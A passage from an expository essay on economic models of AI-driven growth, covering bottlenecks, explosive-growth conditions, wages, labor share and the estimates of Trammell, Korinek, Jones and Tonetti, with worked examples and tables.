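Trammell found the mistake and wrote a correct proof in 2023, so the condition is still correct. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the step as wrong and thanks Trammell. He later added a link to another proof, which he calls elegant, by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Trammell's review found five errors in the chapter beyond the five its authors had already corrected. None overturned a central conclusion, but he warned that they make it harder to trust results that readers have not checked themselves.

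A short argument can replace the faulty one. If we ignore constants and depreciation, capital grows at the rate gK = A/K^(1−α) and technology at the rate gA = K^ξ/A^β. When α, ξ and β are all one half, the product gK³ × gA⁴ grows at the rate ½gK + gA. The product therefore grows faster as it gets larger, fast enough to become infinite in finite time. For other values of α, ξ and β, suitable powers of gK and gA exist exactly when ξ/(1−α) exceeds β.

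### Intelligence that improves itself

In the first three examples, AI becomes more capable because the whole economy does. Good and Vinge instead expected a machine to improve its own intelligence first and then transform everything else. To represent this, Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each type with its own productivity. In their fourth example, the growth rate of cognitive productivity is proportional to its level raised to a power ω. If ω is positive, cognitive productivity becomes infinite at a finite date, for the same reason as technology did in the second example.

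Infinite productivity in cognitive tasks may hardly raise output. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks, is 1 or more, output becomes infinite as well. But physical tasks are almost certainly essential, since thinking alone cannot move a truckload of steel. If half of all tasks are cognitive and σ is 0.5, infinite productivity in that half raises output fourfold, assuming all workers and machines move to physical tasks. Further growth then depends on physical productivity.

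Superintelligent machines could still raise output by inventing better ways to do physical work. Aghion and colleagues assume that physical productivity improves each year by an amount proportional to intelligence raised to some positive power, multiplied by the capital and labor in physical research. They say physical productivity then clearly explodes too.

In fact, not every positive power is enough. Physical productivity becomes infinite on the same date as intelligence only if the power is at least as large as ω. Suppose ω is 1, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year, and the amount of physical research is constant. Intelligence becomes infinite after 50 years. If physical productivity also initially grows by 2 percent a year, and its annual increase is proportional to the square root of intelligence, it has only tripled by then. With no gain in intelligence,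 it would have doubled. Most of the increase in intelligence comes in the last few years, which leaves little time for it to raise physical productivity.

The equation may also overstate the power of intelligence because it multiplies intelligence by laboratories and workers, so a clever enough machine could make unlimited discoveries with one small laboratory. If experiments and thinking are complements, the number and speed of experiments would limit progress instead. Intelligence could therefore explode without an explosion in output, and this would affect AI risk in ways that output alone would not show.

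### Tasks that only people can do

Aghion and colleagues follow their examples with several objections, most of which describe bottlenecks that AI might be unable to remove. The simplest, which comes from the task model, is that some essential tasks may still require human labor.

Such tasks can prevent an explosion but still allow very large gains. If machines did 99 percent of research tasks and σ were 0.5, research input could rise up to 10,000-fold with the same number of researchers. With β at 2, technology would eventually be 100 times more advanced than without automation. This gain would happen only once, but people living through it might not be able to distinguish it from an explosion for a long time.

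How quickly the gain arrives depends on how fast the last tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find in preliminary estimates that capital in key American sectors has improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labor, even after adding improvements that help both equally. In their view, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster, so automating a task brings continuing gains, although weak links still limit the total.

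### Whether ideas run out

A second objection is that good ideas may become so hard to find that even fully automated research slows down. Aghion and colleagues give two possible reasons. One is the burden of knowledge, which is that researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. AI might escape this burden, since it can absorb far more existing knowledge than any one person can.

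The other reason is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, as when people fish out a pond. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond." The objection also applies to self-improving AI, because methods for making machines more intelligent could run out too.

In the second example, rising difficulty determines whether growth explodes, which happens only if β is below 1. It matters less if machines also do all the production, because growth then explodes for any constant β. To stop that explosion, β would have to rise without limit, as it must if the number of possible technologies is finite. Even then, capital accumulation alone would keep the economy growing by 16 percent a year, as in the previous section, rather than 2 percent. That growth would last until the economy ran short of something else, such as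 natural resources.

Each discovery could also increase the number of ideas left to find. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas have about a thousand possible combinations, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. The supply is practically unlimited, and the difficulty is finding the useful combinations.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build a model of AI on this idea. Each researcher can access only part of existing knowledge and use only some of the possible combinations. In the normal case, discoveries rise with the logarithm of the number of combinations. If a researcher's accessible ideas double from 100 to 200, discoveries also only double, even though the number of combinations grows far more. The model then behaves like the standard idea production function.

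If AI makes each researcher more productive by a fixed proportion, technology reaches a higher level but eventually grows at the old rate. If AI gives researchers access to a larger part of existing knowledge, β falls and long-run growth rises. Trammell and Korinek suggest this second effect could happen because large AI models can consider many more ideas at once than a human brain can.

The third way is to get better at predicting which combinations will work, as AI already does for molecules in drug development. If discoveries then rise with some power of the number of combinations, even a very small power, growth explodes. With a power of 0.1, doubling the accessible ideas from 100 to 200 multiplies discoveries about a thousandfold.

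This last result is too sensitive to rely on heavily. Since growth has not exploded, the power must have been zero until now, and the model does not explain why AI would raise it permanently rather than help with a limited set of problems. Someone also has to test the molecule, even when the prediction is good. If testing does not speed up, it becomes the new bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues describe the model more modestly, as one in which AI can speed up growth during a transition.

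### Research that more researchers cannot speed up

All of these results assume that more research input brings faster progress. A rival school of growth theory has a different explanation for why the growing number of researchers has not raised growth. When the population grows, firms develop more kinds of products, so the research effort on each product stays about the same. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post, Trammell considers what this would mean for AI.

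Almost all of these models strangely imply that an economy could produce unlimited growth simply by concentrating its research on fewer and fewer products. Trammell says the economists who built them had not noticed this. The exception is a 1998 model by the economist Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers on the same product add very little. Trammell finds that assumption fairly reasonable, since perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

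If there is a limit to how fast each production process can improve, full automation leads to a Type I explosion, as in the first example, rather than a Type II one. But if the strange implication were true, automated researchers could produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating better than competing firms do, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than human researchers. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

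### Physical limits

Machines might also become able to do every task but get only slightly better at some of them. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. Colossus, a British wartime computer, did about 500,000 operations per second in 1943, and the fastest supercomputer in 2016 did about 90 quadrillion. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of a fuel's heat that any engine can turn into useful work. A plant that already converts half the heat can at most double its output from the same fuel.

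If essential tasks like this cannot improve much, technology as a whole cannot become infinitely productive. That rules out a Type II explosion, but growth could still be rapid. Suppose machines can do every task, but only half of the tasks can improve without limit. With σ at 0.5, output eventually rises to four times the capital stock. At a saving rate of 21 percent, the economy would then grow by 79 percent a year, even if the other half of the tasks never improved. The physical limits on individual machines would not lower that figure, but natural resources could lower it considerably.

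Aghion and colleagues also call Moore's law a possible cautionary tale, because faster computing has not accelerated economic growth. But this is weak evidence about AI that takes over tasks computers could not do before, since such AI would remove bottlenecks instead of improving what was already plentiful.

Trammell thinks it misses the point to object that infinite output is impossible, since constant exponential growth cannot last forever either.

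### The reward for innovating

Even if explosive growth were technically possible, firms might not pay for the research it requires. An innovator earns profits only until a better product arrives, so faster innovation leaves less time to recover the cost of research. Aghion and colleagues also suggest that firms might keep inventions secret instead of patenting them if AI could immediately copy anything a patent disclosed.

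Aghion and colleagues develop the first argument in an appendix, where they model innovation in two stages. First, a new general-purpose technology arrives, and machines can make this happen faster. Then human researchers have to find a product that uses it, and the successful firm has a monopoly until somebody finds a product for the next technology. They conclude that if AI makes the first stage instantaneous, the reward for human research disappears and growth falls to zero.

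But this does not follow from their equations. When a new technology arrives, the existing monopolist keeps its market until human researchers find the product that will replace it. If the first stage takes no time, the model becomes an ordinary one-stage model of creative destruction, in which research and growth are normally positive.

For example, suppose each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, and output is proportional to the square root of the labor that makes the intermediate good. If the whole workforce did research, it would find a new product every five years on average. When general-purpose technologies arrive every ten years on average, 75 percent of workers do research while a new technology still lacks a product, and long-run growth is 1.1 percent. When the technologies arrive instantly, only 43 percent do research, but growth rises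 to about 1.6 percent. AI discourages human research in this example, as Aghion and colleagues argue, but the faster first stage raises growth by more than the lost research lowers it.

Aghion and colleagues mention two limits to their argument. If machines could do the second stage too, growth could explode again. And if speeding up the first stage cost money, firms would stop paying for it as human research declined, so the extreme case would never occur.

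Trammell and Korinek raise a more general version of the objection. In many models of creative destruction, capital is already the only input to research, and growth still does not explode. Innovations in these models have to arrive slowly enough to be profitable, and replacing human researchers with machines would not change that. However, this limits what private firms will pay for rather than what research can achieve. A government that funded research directly would not need each discovery to earn monopoly profits.

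## Trammell and Korinek's survey: one framework for growth, wages and the labor share

The models described so far make different assumptions about saving, land and research as well as about AI, so their conclusions are hard to compare. Trammell and Korinek restated about a dozen of them in one notation and worked out what each implies for growth, wages and labor's share of income.

### From "a vast range of possibilities" to robust results

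The Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford where Trammell worked, published the survey as a working paper in October 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI also lists it among its research. Trammell and Korinek wrote for "anyone comfortable with a moderate amount of mathematical notation." They hoped to help economists understand the possibilities that concern people who expect a singularity, and to teach those people some economics.

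The first version sorted the possible effects on growth into four groups. AI might lower growth, raise it to a new constant rate as the Industrial Revolution did, make it accelerate forever (a Type I explosion), or make output infinite at a finite date (Type II). Wages might fall, rise more slowly than output, keep pace with it, or rise faster, which would raise labor's share. Trammell and Korinek did not try to predict which would happen.

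In the NBER version of October 2023, Trammell and Korinek dropped the subtitle about a "vast range of possibilities", organized the material around the Kaldor facts, and concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth through both production and research. In the September 2025 revision, they called it a robust finding that automating production sharply raises growth and lowers labor's share, but doubted that automating research would do the same by itself. They left the direction of wages open. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026.

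Part of the change comes from the 2025 version's narrower scope. The early versions also cover AI that only makes machines better at what they already do. If σ between capital and labor stays below 1, such AI leaves long-run growth unchanged and pushes labor's share up toward 100 percent. The 2025 version starts from AI that has already made capital a gross substitute for labor, so its finding that fast growth follows under almost any standard assumptions depends on machines being able to replace workers.

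### Machines that build machines

A shortage of people can limit growth in two places, the production of goods and research. AI could remove either limit or both.

Suppose technology makes workers 2 percent more productive each year, and saving could enlarge the capital stock by 15 percent a year if machines worked without people. While capital and labor are gross complements, the economy grows at the lower rate, because extra machines are nearly useless without workers. Once capital and labor become gross substitutes, growth jumps from 2 to 15 percent, even though neither underlying rate has changed.

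The size of the jump depends on how fast machines can reproduce. Suppose an economy saves 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. If capital produces its own value in a year, growth is 15 percent. If it takes four months, growth is 55 percent. If it takes three years, roughly what American capital takes today with human help, growth is under 2 percent. Trammell and Korinek allow for this exception, which would eventually disappear if machines steadily improved. If they improved by 2 percent a year, they would be twice as productive after 35 years, and growth would be about 8 percent.

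Trammell sees no deep theoretical reason why growth could not be much faster. In the Hear This Idea interview *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), he points out that mold in a Petri dish grows by more than 2 percent a year.

However, the machines have to be able to replicate without people. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray modeled an economy where robots can replace any worker who makes final goods, but making robots also takes labor. If only people can supply that labor, output rises to a higher ceiling and stops, and labor's share approaches 100 percent. For growth to continue, a robot working in a robot factory with plenty of equipment must produce more than one robot before it wears out. If a robot is half as productive there as a person, a person must be able to make more than two in that time.

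Capital could also replicate itself while consumer goods still require people. Suppose the production function for consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas, with a capital exponent of one third. If capital grows by 15 percent a year, consumption grows by 5 percent, and workers keep receiving two thirds of what consumers spend. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because the result holds only if σ in consumer goods is exactly 1. If σ is lower, labor still limits consumption, and if it is higher, labor's share disappears.

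Normally, then, faster growth and a falling labor share occur together. Trammell and Korinek credit the explanation to Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, whose 2018 paper is titled *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer Is Yes)*. Berg and his coauthors work through several more complicated ways of combining capital and labor, with broadly the same result in each. If substitution is easy enough, better machines raise capital's share but also average wages.

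### Research without people

If machines do the research while making goods still takes labor, the size of the economy limits how many machines can do research. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the rate of population growth when people do the research, and at λ/(β − λ) times that rate when machines do, provided β is larger than λ. Trammell and Korinek take λ/β to be about one third, following an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors. If the population grows 1 percent a year, automating research then raises the long-run growth rate of technology from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If the population is constant, technology growth still slows toward zero.

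The short run could be quite different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with AI software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as the world has human researchers today. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow 64-fold in five years.

Research could therefore speed up greatly before a shortage of people to build chips slowed it down again. In the meantime, research might produce machines that can do all other work, which would make the acceleration permanent. The long-run effect is modest only if production still needs people after research is automated.

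Technology can also improve as a by-product of production. Robin Hanson modeled this kind of learning by doing in a 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In Trammell and Korinek's version, λ measures how much extra production speeds up progress. Growth explodes once machines do more than β/(β + λ) of the tasks in a Cobb-Douglas economy. If β is three times λ, the threshold is three quarters.

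### The scenarios side by side

The table restates the scenarios from the survey's 2025 version. It assumes that capital grows faster than the population and that, once machines can replace workers, technological progress improves machines rather than workers. "Higher" means a permanent rise to a new growth rate. The "fixed resource" is something like land, which earns a constant share of income.

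| What machines take over | Other assumptions | Growth | Labor's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Imperfect gross substitutes | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Accelerate without limit |
| Production | Perfect substitutes | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Production of capital goods | Consumer goods are Cobb-Douglas | Type I explosion | Stays above zero | Accelerate without limit |
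| Production | Imperfect gross substitutes, fixed resource | Higher | Falls to zero | Could rise or fall |
| Production | Perfect substitutes, fixed resource | Higher | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Research | λ below β | Higher | Depends on production | Depends on production |
| Research | λ equal to β | Type I explosion | Depends on production | Depends on production |
| Research | λ above β | Type II explosion | Depends on production | Depends on production |
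| Research | More researchers cannot speed up progress past a limit | Higher | Depends on production | Depends on production |
| Research | Innovations must stay profitable (creative destruction) | Could rise or fall | Depends on production | Depends on production |
| Both | Fixed resource and very weak research feedback | Higher, or Type I explosion | Depends on production | Depends on production |
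| Both | Any other case in which ideas get harder to find | Type II explosion | Depends on production | Depends on production |

The rows for research assume a growing population. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy where machines do all the work, but a natural resource is a gross complement to all other inputs and so limits output just as labor did.

### Why wages can soar while labor's share vanishes

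The average wage equals labor's share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises if output per worker grows faster than labor's share shrinks, as in Nordhaus's simulation. Trammell and Korinek show more generally that more or better capital cannot lower the average wage if capital and labor are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output.

The rule holds because what capital and labor earn adds up to total output. An extra machine raises output by what it earns. If capital has diminishing returns, the extra machine also lowers what existing machines earn, and workers receive what the owners of those machines lose. Under perfect substitution, capital has no diminishing returns, so the wage stays at what a person can produce alone.

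Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once the capital stock catches up with the larger workforce. If their skills differ, total wages for existing workers must rise, although those in the jobs that immigrants do best may earn less.

Consumers may also keep paying for human work that machines could do. Total real spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, even though engines replaced them in most uses. Korinek suggests that people might stay in demand for childcare, sports and the arts, religious services, and oversight of AI. Economic theory does not determine how much such work would pay.

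### When capital leaves the workers

Wages can fall if robots improve but the equipment people use does not. Suppose some firms use only robots, while others combine workers and equipment in a Cobb-Douglas function with an equipment exponent of one third. Investors put their money where it earns most, so equipment has to earn as much as robots. If robots become four times as productive, investors move capital out of the firms with workers until equipment there also earns four times as much. By then, each worker has an eighth as much equipment, and the wage has halved.

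Trammell and Korinek call such progress "labor-depleting" because it affects wages as if workers had become less productive. In this example, wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. The general rule still holds for progress that improves all capital equally.

Trammell and Korinek think it would be very hard to protect wages forever by steering technology toward tools that help workers, as many people hope to do. Once labor no longer limits production, research that improves machines pays better than research that improves workers, so this policy would become more and more expensive.

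### What a fixed supply of land changes

Land and other natural resources can also make wages fall, and they affect growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent and say it is not noticeably rising. Suppose land always earns 5 percent of income and the population is constant.

Today, capital earns about a third of income. If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises directly by 1 percent. The extra output leads to 1 percent more capital, which raises output by another third of a percent, and so on. The total increase is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5 percent. When machines replace workers and capital's share rises to 95 percent of income, the total becomes 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + ... = 20 percent. In general, the total increase is the initial increase divided by the share of income that does not go to capital.

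| | Multiplier | Growth if technology improves by 1.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today (capital earns a third of income) | 1.5 | 2% |
| Full automation of production, land earns 20% | 5 | 6.5% |
| Full automation of production, land earns 10% | 10 | 13% |
| Full automation of production, land earns 5% | 20 | 26% |
| Full automation of production, land earns 1% | 100 | 130% |

Land turns the Type I explosion into constant growth, but if land's share is 5 percent, growth still exceeds Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent. If machines also do the research, a resource share of 5 percent prevents a Type II explosion only if β is at least 20 times λ.

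Wages do worse because people now share the land with more and more machines. If technology improves only machines, wages fall whenever σ between capital and labor is above the multiplier in the table. That threshold is 20 with a 5 percent land share, so machines would have to be nearly perfect substitutes for workers, but it drops to 5 with a 20 percent share.

If substitution is perfect, wages fall at the rate at which machines improve. When that rate is 1.3 percent a year and land earns 5 percent, wages halve in about 53 years while output doubles about every three years. In the table of scenarios, wages fall to zero in this case, but they would take centuries to get close.

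### Hanson's robots

The case of perfect substitution with land comes from the same 2001 paper by Hanson, fourteen years before Nordhaus's. In Hanson's model, machines that can do any job are possible from the start but cost too much. Capital accumulates and wages rise until a robot is cheaper than a worker. Hanson assumed that the cost of computing halves every two years. With roughly realistic values for everything else, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once robots become cheaper, according to Trammell and Korinek. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices, according to Hear This Idea.

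If technology improves equipment but not robots, wages stagnate instead of falling, and growth still rises, though by less.

The 2025 version has a simpler model of the threshold. If capital's exponent is one third, it pays to build robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace a worker. If such a robot costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000. If capital per worker starts at $250,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches the threshold in 35 years, even if robots never get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually, as long as machines can do all work at some price. Rapid progress in AI would bring it sooner but isn't required.

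### When land is essential

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a similar model by making land a gross complement to capital and labor. At first, land is plentiful and cheap. Capital accumulates, some of it as robots, while wages stagnate. Eventually the scarcity of land limits output, so growth stops, landowners receive nearly all income and wages fall to zero. Hanson's economy keeps growing because σ between land and the other inputs is 1.

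Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. The world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are present in low concentrations nearly everywhere in the crust.

But a 5,000-fold margin is only about 12 doublings. If energy use grew in line with output, the margin would last more than 400 years at 2 percent growth but only about 37 years at 26 percent. Today's abundant energy is therefore weak evidence that energy would not constrain an economy growing this fast, unless energy use per unit of output also falls sharply.

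Trammell and Korinek partly acknowledge this. They note that other inputs substitute poorly for energy in the short run and better in the long run, which suggests that the resource share has stayed low only because technology keeps making resource use more efficient. If growth continues to require such improvements, its long-run rate depends on how fast they come. In that case, growth eventually slows when λ is below β, even if machines do all production and research. They still expect a long period of acceleration first, because growth starts to slow only once resources take a much larger share of income.

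### Who saves

Most of these models fix the saving rate, but automation could change it. Korinek and Stiglitz also considered an economy that starts with no capital, where machines last one period and can replace workers perfectly. Suppose people value a dollar in the next period at 95 cents. They save nothing until a dollar's worth of machines returns more than about $1.05. A small improvement in machines can therefore start saving and growth in an economy that had neither. Wages don't change, and labor's share falls toward zero.

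Automation also moves income between people who save different amounts. The early versions of the survey describe a 2012 model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which, as in Benzell's work, robots lower the wages that young workers save from, so output eventually falls. Berg, Buffie and Zanna stress that people who live mainly on wages actually save less than those who live mainly on capital income. Their evidence suggests that a shift of income toward capital would raise saving and growth, so the Sachs and Kotlikoff result is better read as a risk than as the likely outcome.

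### Limits, speeds and odds

The survey compares the states that economies approach in the long run, which can be a poor guide to the decades before. In the land example, long-run growth is 26 percent a year. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and we ignore what human workers add. If capital at first needs three years to produce its own value, growth starts at about 3 percent and reaches 13 percent after a century and 22 percent after two centuries. If capital needs one year, growth starts at about 16 percent and reaches 20 percent after 50 years. Both economies belong in the same row of the table, although people would experience a sudden transformation only in the second.

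*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a later paper on Anthropic's website, deals directly with the transition, covering the years up to 2030. In its "extreme change" scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, far above the forecasts the paper uses for comparison, which add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The survey's models also treat output as a single good, or at most a few. This matters because official GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by the good's share of spending, as Trammell (2025) explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. If the supply of existing goods grows by 30 percent a year but people spend only 10 percent of their money on them, and the rest on new goods whose supply grows by 1 percent, measured growth is 3.9 percent. Productive capacity could thus accelerate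 greatly while GDP growth slowed, so the robust result about growth applies more safely to what an economy can produce than to official statistics.

None of the versions gives probabilities. In a footnote, Trammell and Korinek refer readers to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated a chance of about 50 percent that economic growth would rise at least tenfold if developers built AI this century that could do all cognitive work as well as skilled people.

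The number of rows in the table that end in explosive growth cannot replace such an estimate, because the rows reflect which models economists chose to write. Trammell and Korinek say that economists usually consider only models with constant long-run growth. This makes explosive growth look rarer than theory alone would suggest. The 2025 version has the opposite bias because it leaves out models in which AI improves machines without making them good substitutes for people.

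The likelihood of each row depends mostly on how easily machines can replace people in the hardest tasks, how β compares with λ, and how well an economy can substitute for scarce resources.

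## How strong the bottlenecks and the research feedback are

Economists have tried to measure σ, which determines how severe the bottlenecks are, and λ/β, which determines how strongly automated research speeds up further research. Most estimates of σ are below 1. Estimates of λ/β run from about 1/3 for the whole economy to about 5 for computer chips, a range wide enough to allow either fading progress or runaway growth.

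### Estimates of σ

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of σ between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, but they concluded that the best evidence points to about 0.3. At least half of the difference comes from selective reporting. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers tend to discard estimates that are too low by chance and keep those that are too high. The rest comes from studies that compare countries instead of industries or firms, or that ignore how firms respond to the cost of capital.

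Other recent estimates are somewhat higher but still below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite one study with a range of 0.4 to 0.5 and another with 0.5 to 0.7.

Task models depend on σ between tasks, which is lower than σ between capital and labor. When wages rise, firms use more of what machines already make, and they also give machines some tasks that people used to do. Estimates for capital and labor include both responses, but σ between tasks includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks. Their draft of March 2026 sets it to 0.3, and a later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

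They also point out that the share of American business income paid for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect this if σ were below 1. But it mainly shows how well faster computers substitute for other inputs in jobs computers already did.

A low σ also does not prevent rapid growth if machines eventually do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that when σ is low, most of the gain comes as the last tasks are automated. The table illustrates this with an economy where automating a task multiplies its output by 100 and leaves the output of the other tasks unchanged.

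| σ between tasks | Output with 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 100 |

With σ at 0.3, automating the first 99 percent of tasks raises output about sevenfold, and automating the last 1 percent raises it another 14-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu think slow automation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though they count it among the more compelling objections. It could do so only if AI needed far more computing power and data to automate the last tasks than to start speeding up growth.

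### Unlimited software

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Charles Jones calculates in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if everyone had unlimited software today, the economy would be only about 2 percent richer.

The calculation is easiest with σ at 0.5, when output works like the average speed of a trip. Software's 2 percent of spending then corresponds to 2 percent of the travel time. Unlimited software reduces that part to zero, so the trip takes 98 percent as long and the average speed rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. For other values of σ, if s is the share of spending on the tasks that become unlimited, output rises by a factor of

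(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labor (one third of GDP) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all inputs | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The familiar 2 percent figure thus assumes a σ of 0.5. With Jones and Tonetti's own value of 0.3, the gain is less than 1 percent. The second row is their example of AI that does all cognitive work, for which they give a gain of 18 percent. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a later version in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, which matches a σ of 0.2.

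The formula assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, but unlimited software would free the people and equipment that now produce software. If they move to other work and σ is 0.5, total output rises by about 4 percent instead of 2. For cognitive work, with σ at 0.3, the gain rises from 19 to about 48 percent if the displaced half of the workforce moves to physical tasks and does them as well as the people already there.

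The example also covers only what software does today. A program that could replace an accountant or a lawyer would take over work that the statistics count as labor, so it belongs in the second row of the table. The 2 percent figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that cheap code alone would transform the economy, but it has little bearing on AI that can do most office work.

### How much past growth came from automation

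Jones and Tonetti use their model to divide past growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

The first part, the baseline, is how much better people get at individual tasks, plus other gains such as better products. The second part is the extra gain from using machines, which improve faster, for some tasks.

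In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business from 1950 to 2023, effective labor per worker grew by 2.3 percent a year. Some of that growth came from automation, which concentrates workers on fewer tasks. They estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this raised effective labor by 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 percent a year, leaving about −0.1 percent from other sources. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The smallest gap across the sectors they study is 3.2 points, compared with a minimum of 5 in the January draft.

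The baseline can be near zero even though people have become better educated since 1950, because the official figures already subtract the effect of rising education. Jones and Tonetti say that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than a graduate was in 1950.

The share of growth that came from automation depends on whether one counts the gains from machines improving after they take over a task. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. To include the later gains, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero, and at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared.

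In the industries where Jones and Tonetti instead stop automation in 1987, the loss is 57 percent of productivity growth for motor vehicles, 50 percent for retail and software, and 20 percent for computers. Their January draft attributed essentially all growth since 1950 to automation, but *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, puts the share at around half.

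### The assumption behind the accounting

The results depend on the assumption that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people still do. Suppose 100 workers do 20 tasks, with five workers on each. The assumption holds if machines take over a task that employs five or more people. If they take over a task that employs only one, automation frees little labor and accounts for less of the growth in effective labor.

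Jones and Tonetti justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Work that people do slowly takes a lot of labor, so it would tend to be automated early. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. Official statistics don't cover this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that were essential in each sector throughout the period and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. The estimated automated share for private business rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

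The result depends heavily on these estimates. If machines had taken over tasks at half the estimated rate, the baseline for private business would be 1.1 percent a year, machines would have improved only 0.1 percentage points faster than people, and automation would explain almost none of the growth. The same would be true if the estimated rate were right but newly automated tasks used only half as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times.

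The results are less sensitive to σ. The share of growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 is 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and 134 percent with σ at 0.5. A figure above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. The accounting is therefore good evidence that automation was important if the ChatGPT estimates are roughly right, but weak evidence of how important.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that part of output funds research. Research makes machines better, which leads firms to automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They set λ to 1 and β to 3.

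In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have in private business. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The table uses figures from his May 2026 slides, which are slightly higher than those in the March draft.

| | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
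|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | About 2% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Growth in 2060 | 2.6% | Infinite income by about this date |
| Income in 2040 compared with steady 2% growth | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Income in 2050 compared with steady 2% growth | About 1.1 times | 23.5 times |

The entry for infinite income comes from the March draft. The January draft had only the first simulation, which put income 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. These gains fell to 3 and 13 percent in the March draft, then rose to 4 and 15 percent in May.

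Each simulation has three versions. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the third version, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income stays somewhat above a third. When machines improve as they did in the past, the three paths look almost the same for about 75 years, so we could learn little from the next few decades of data about whether some tasks will always need people.

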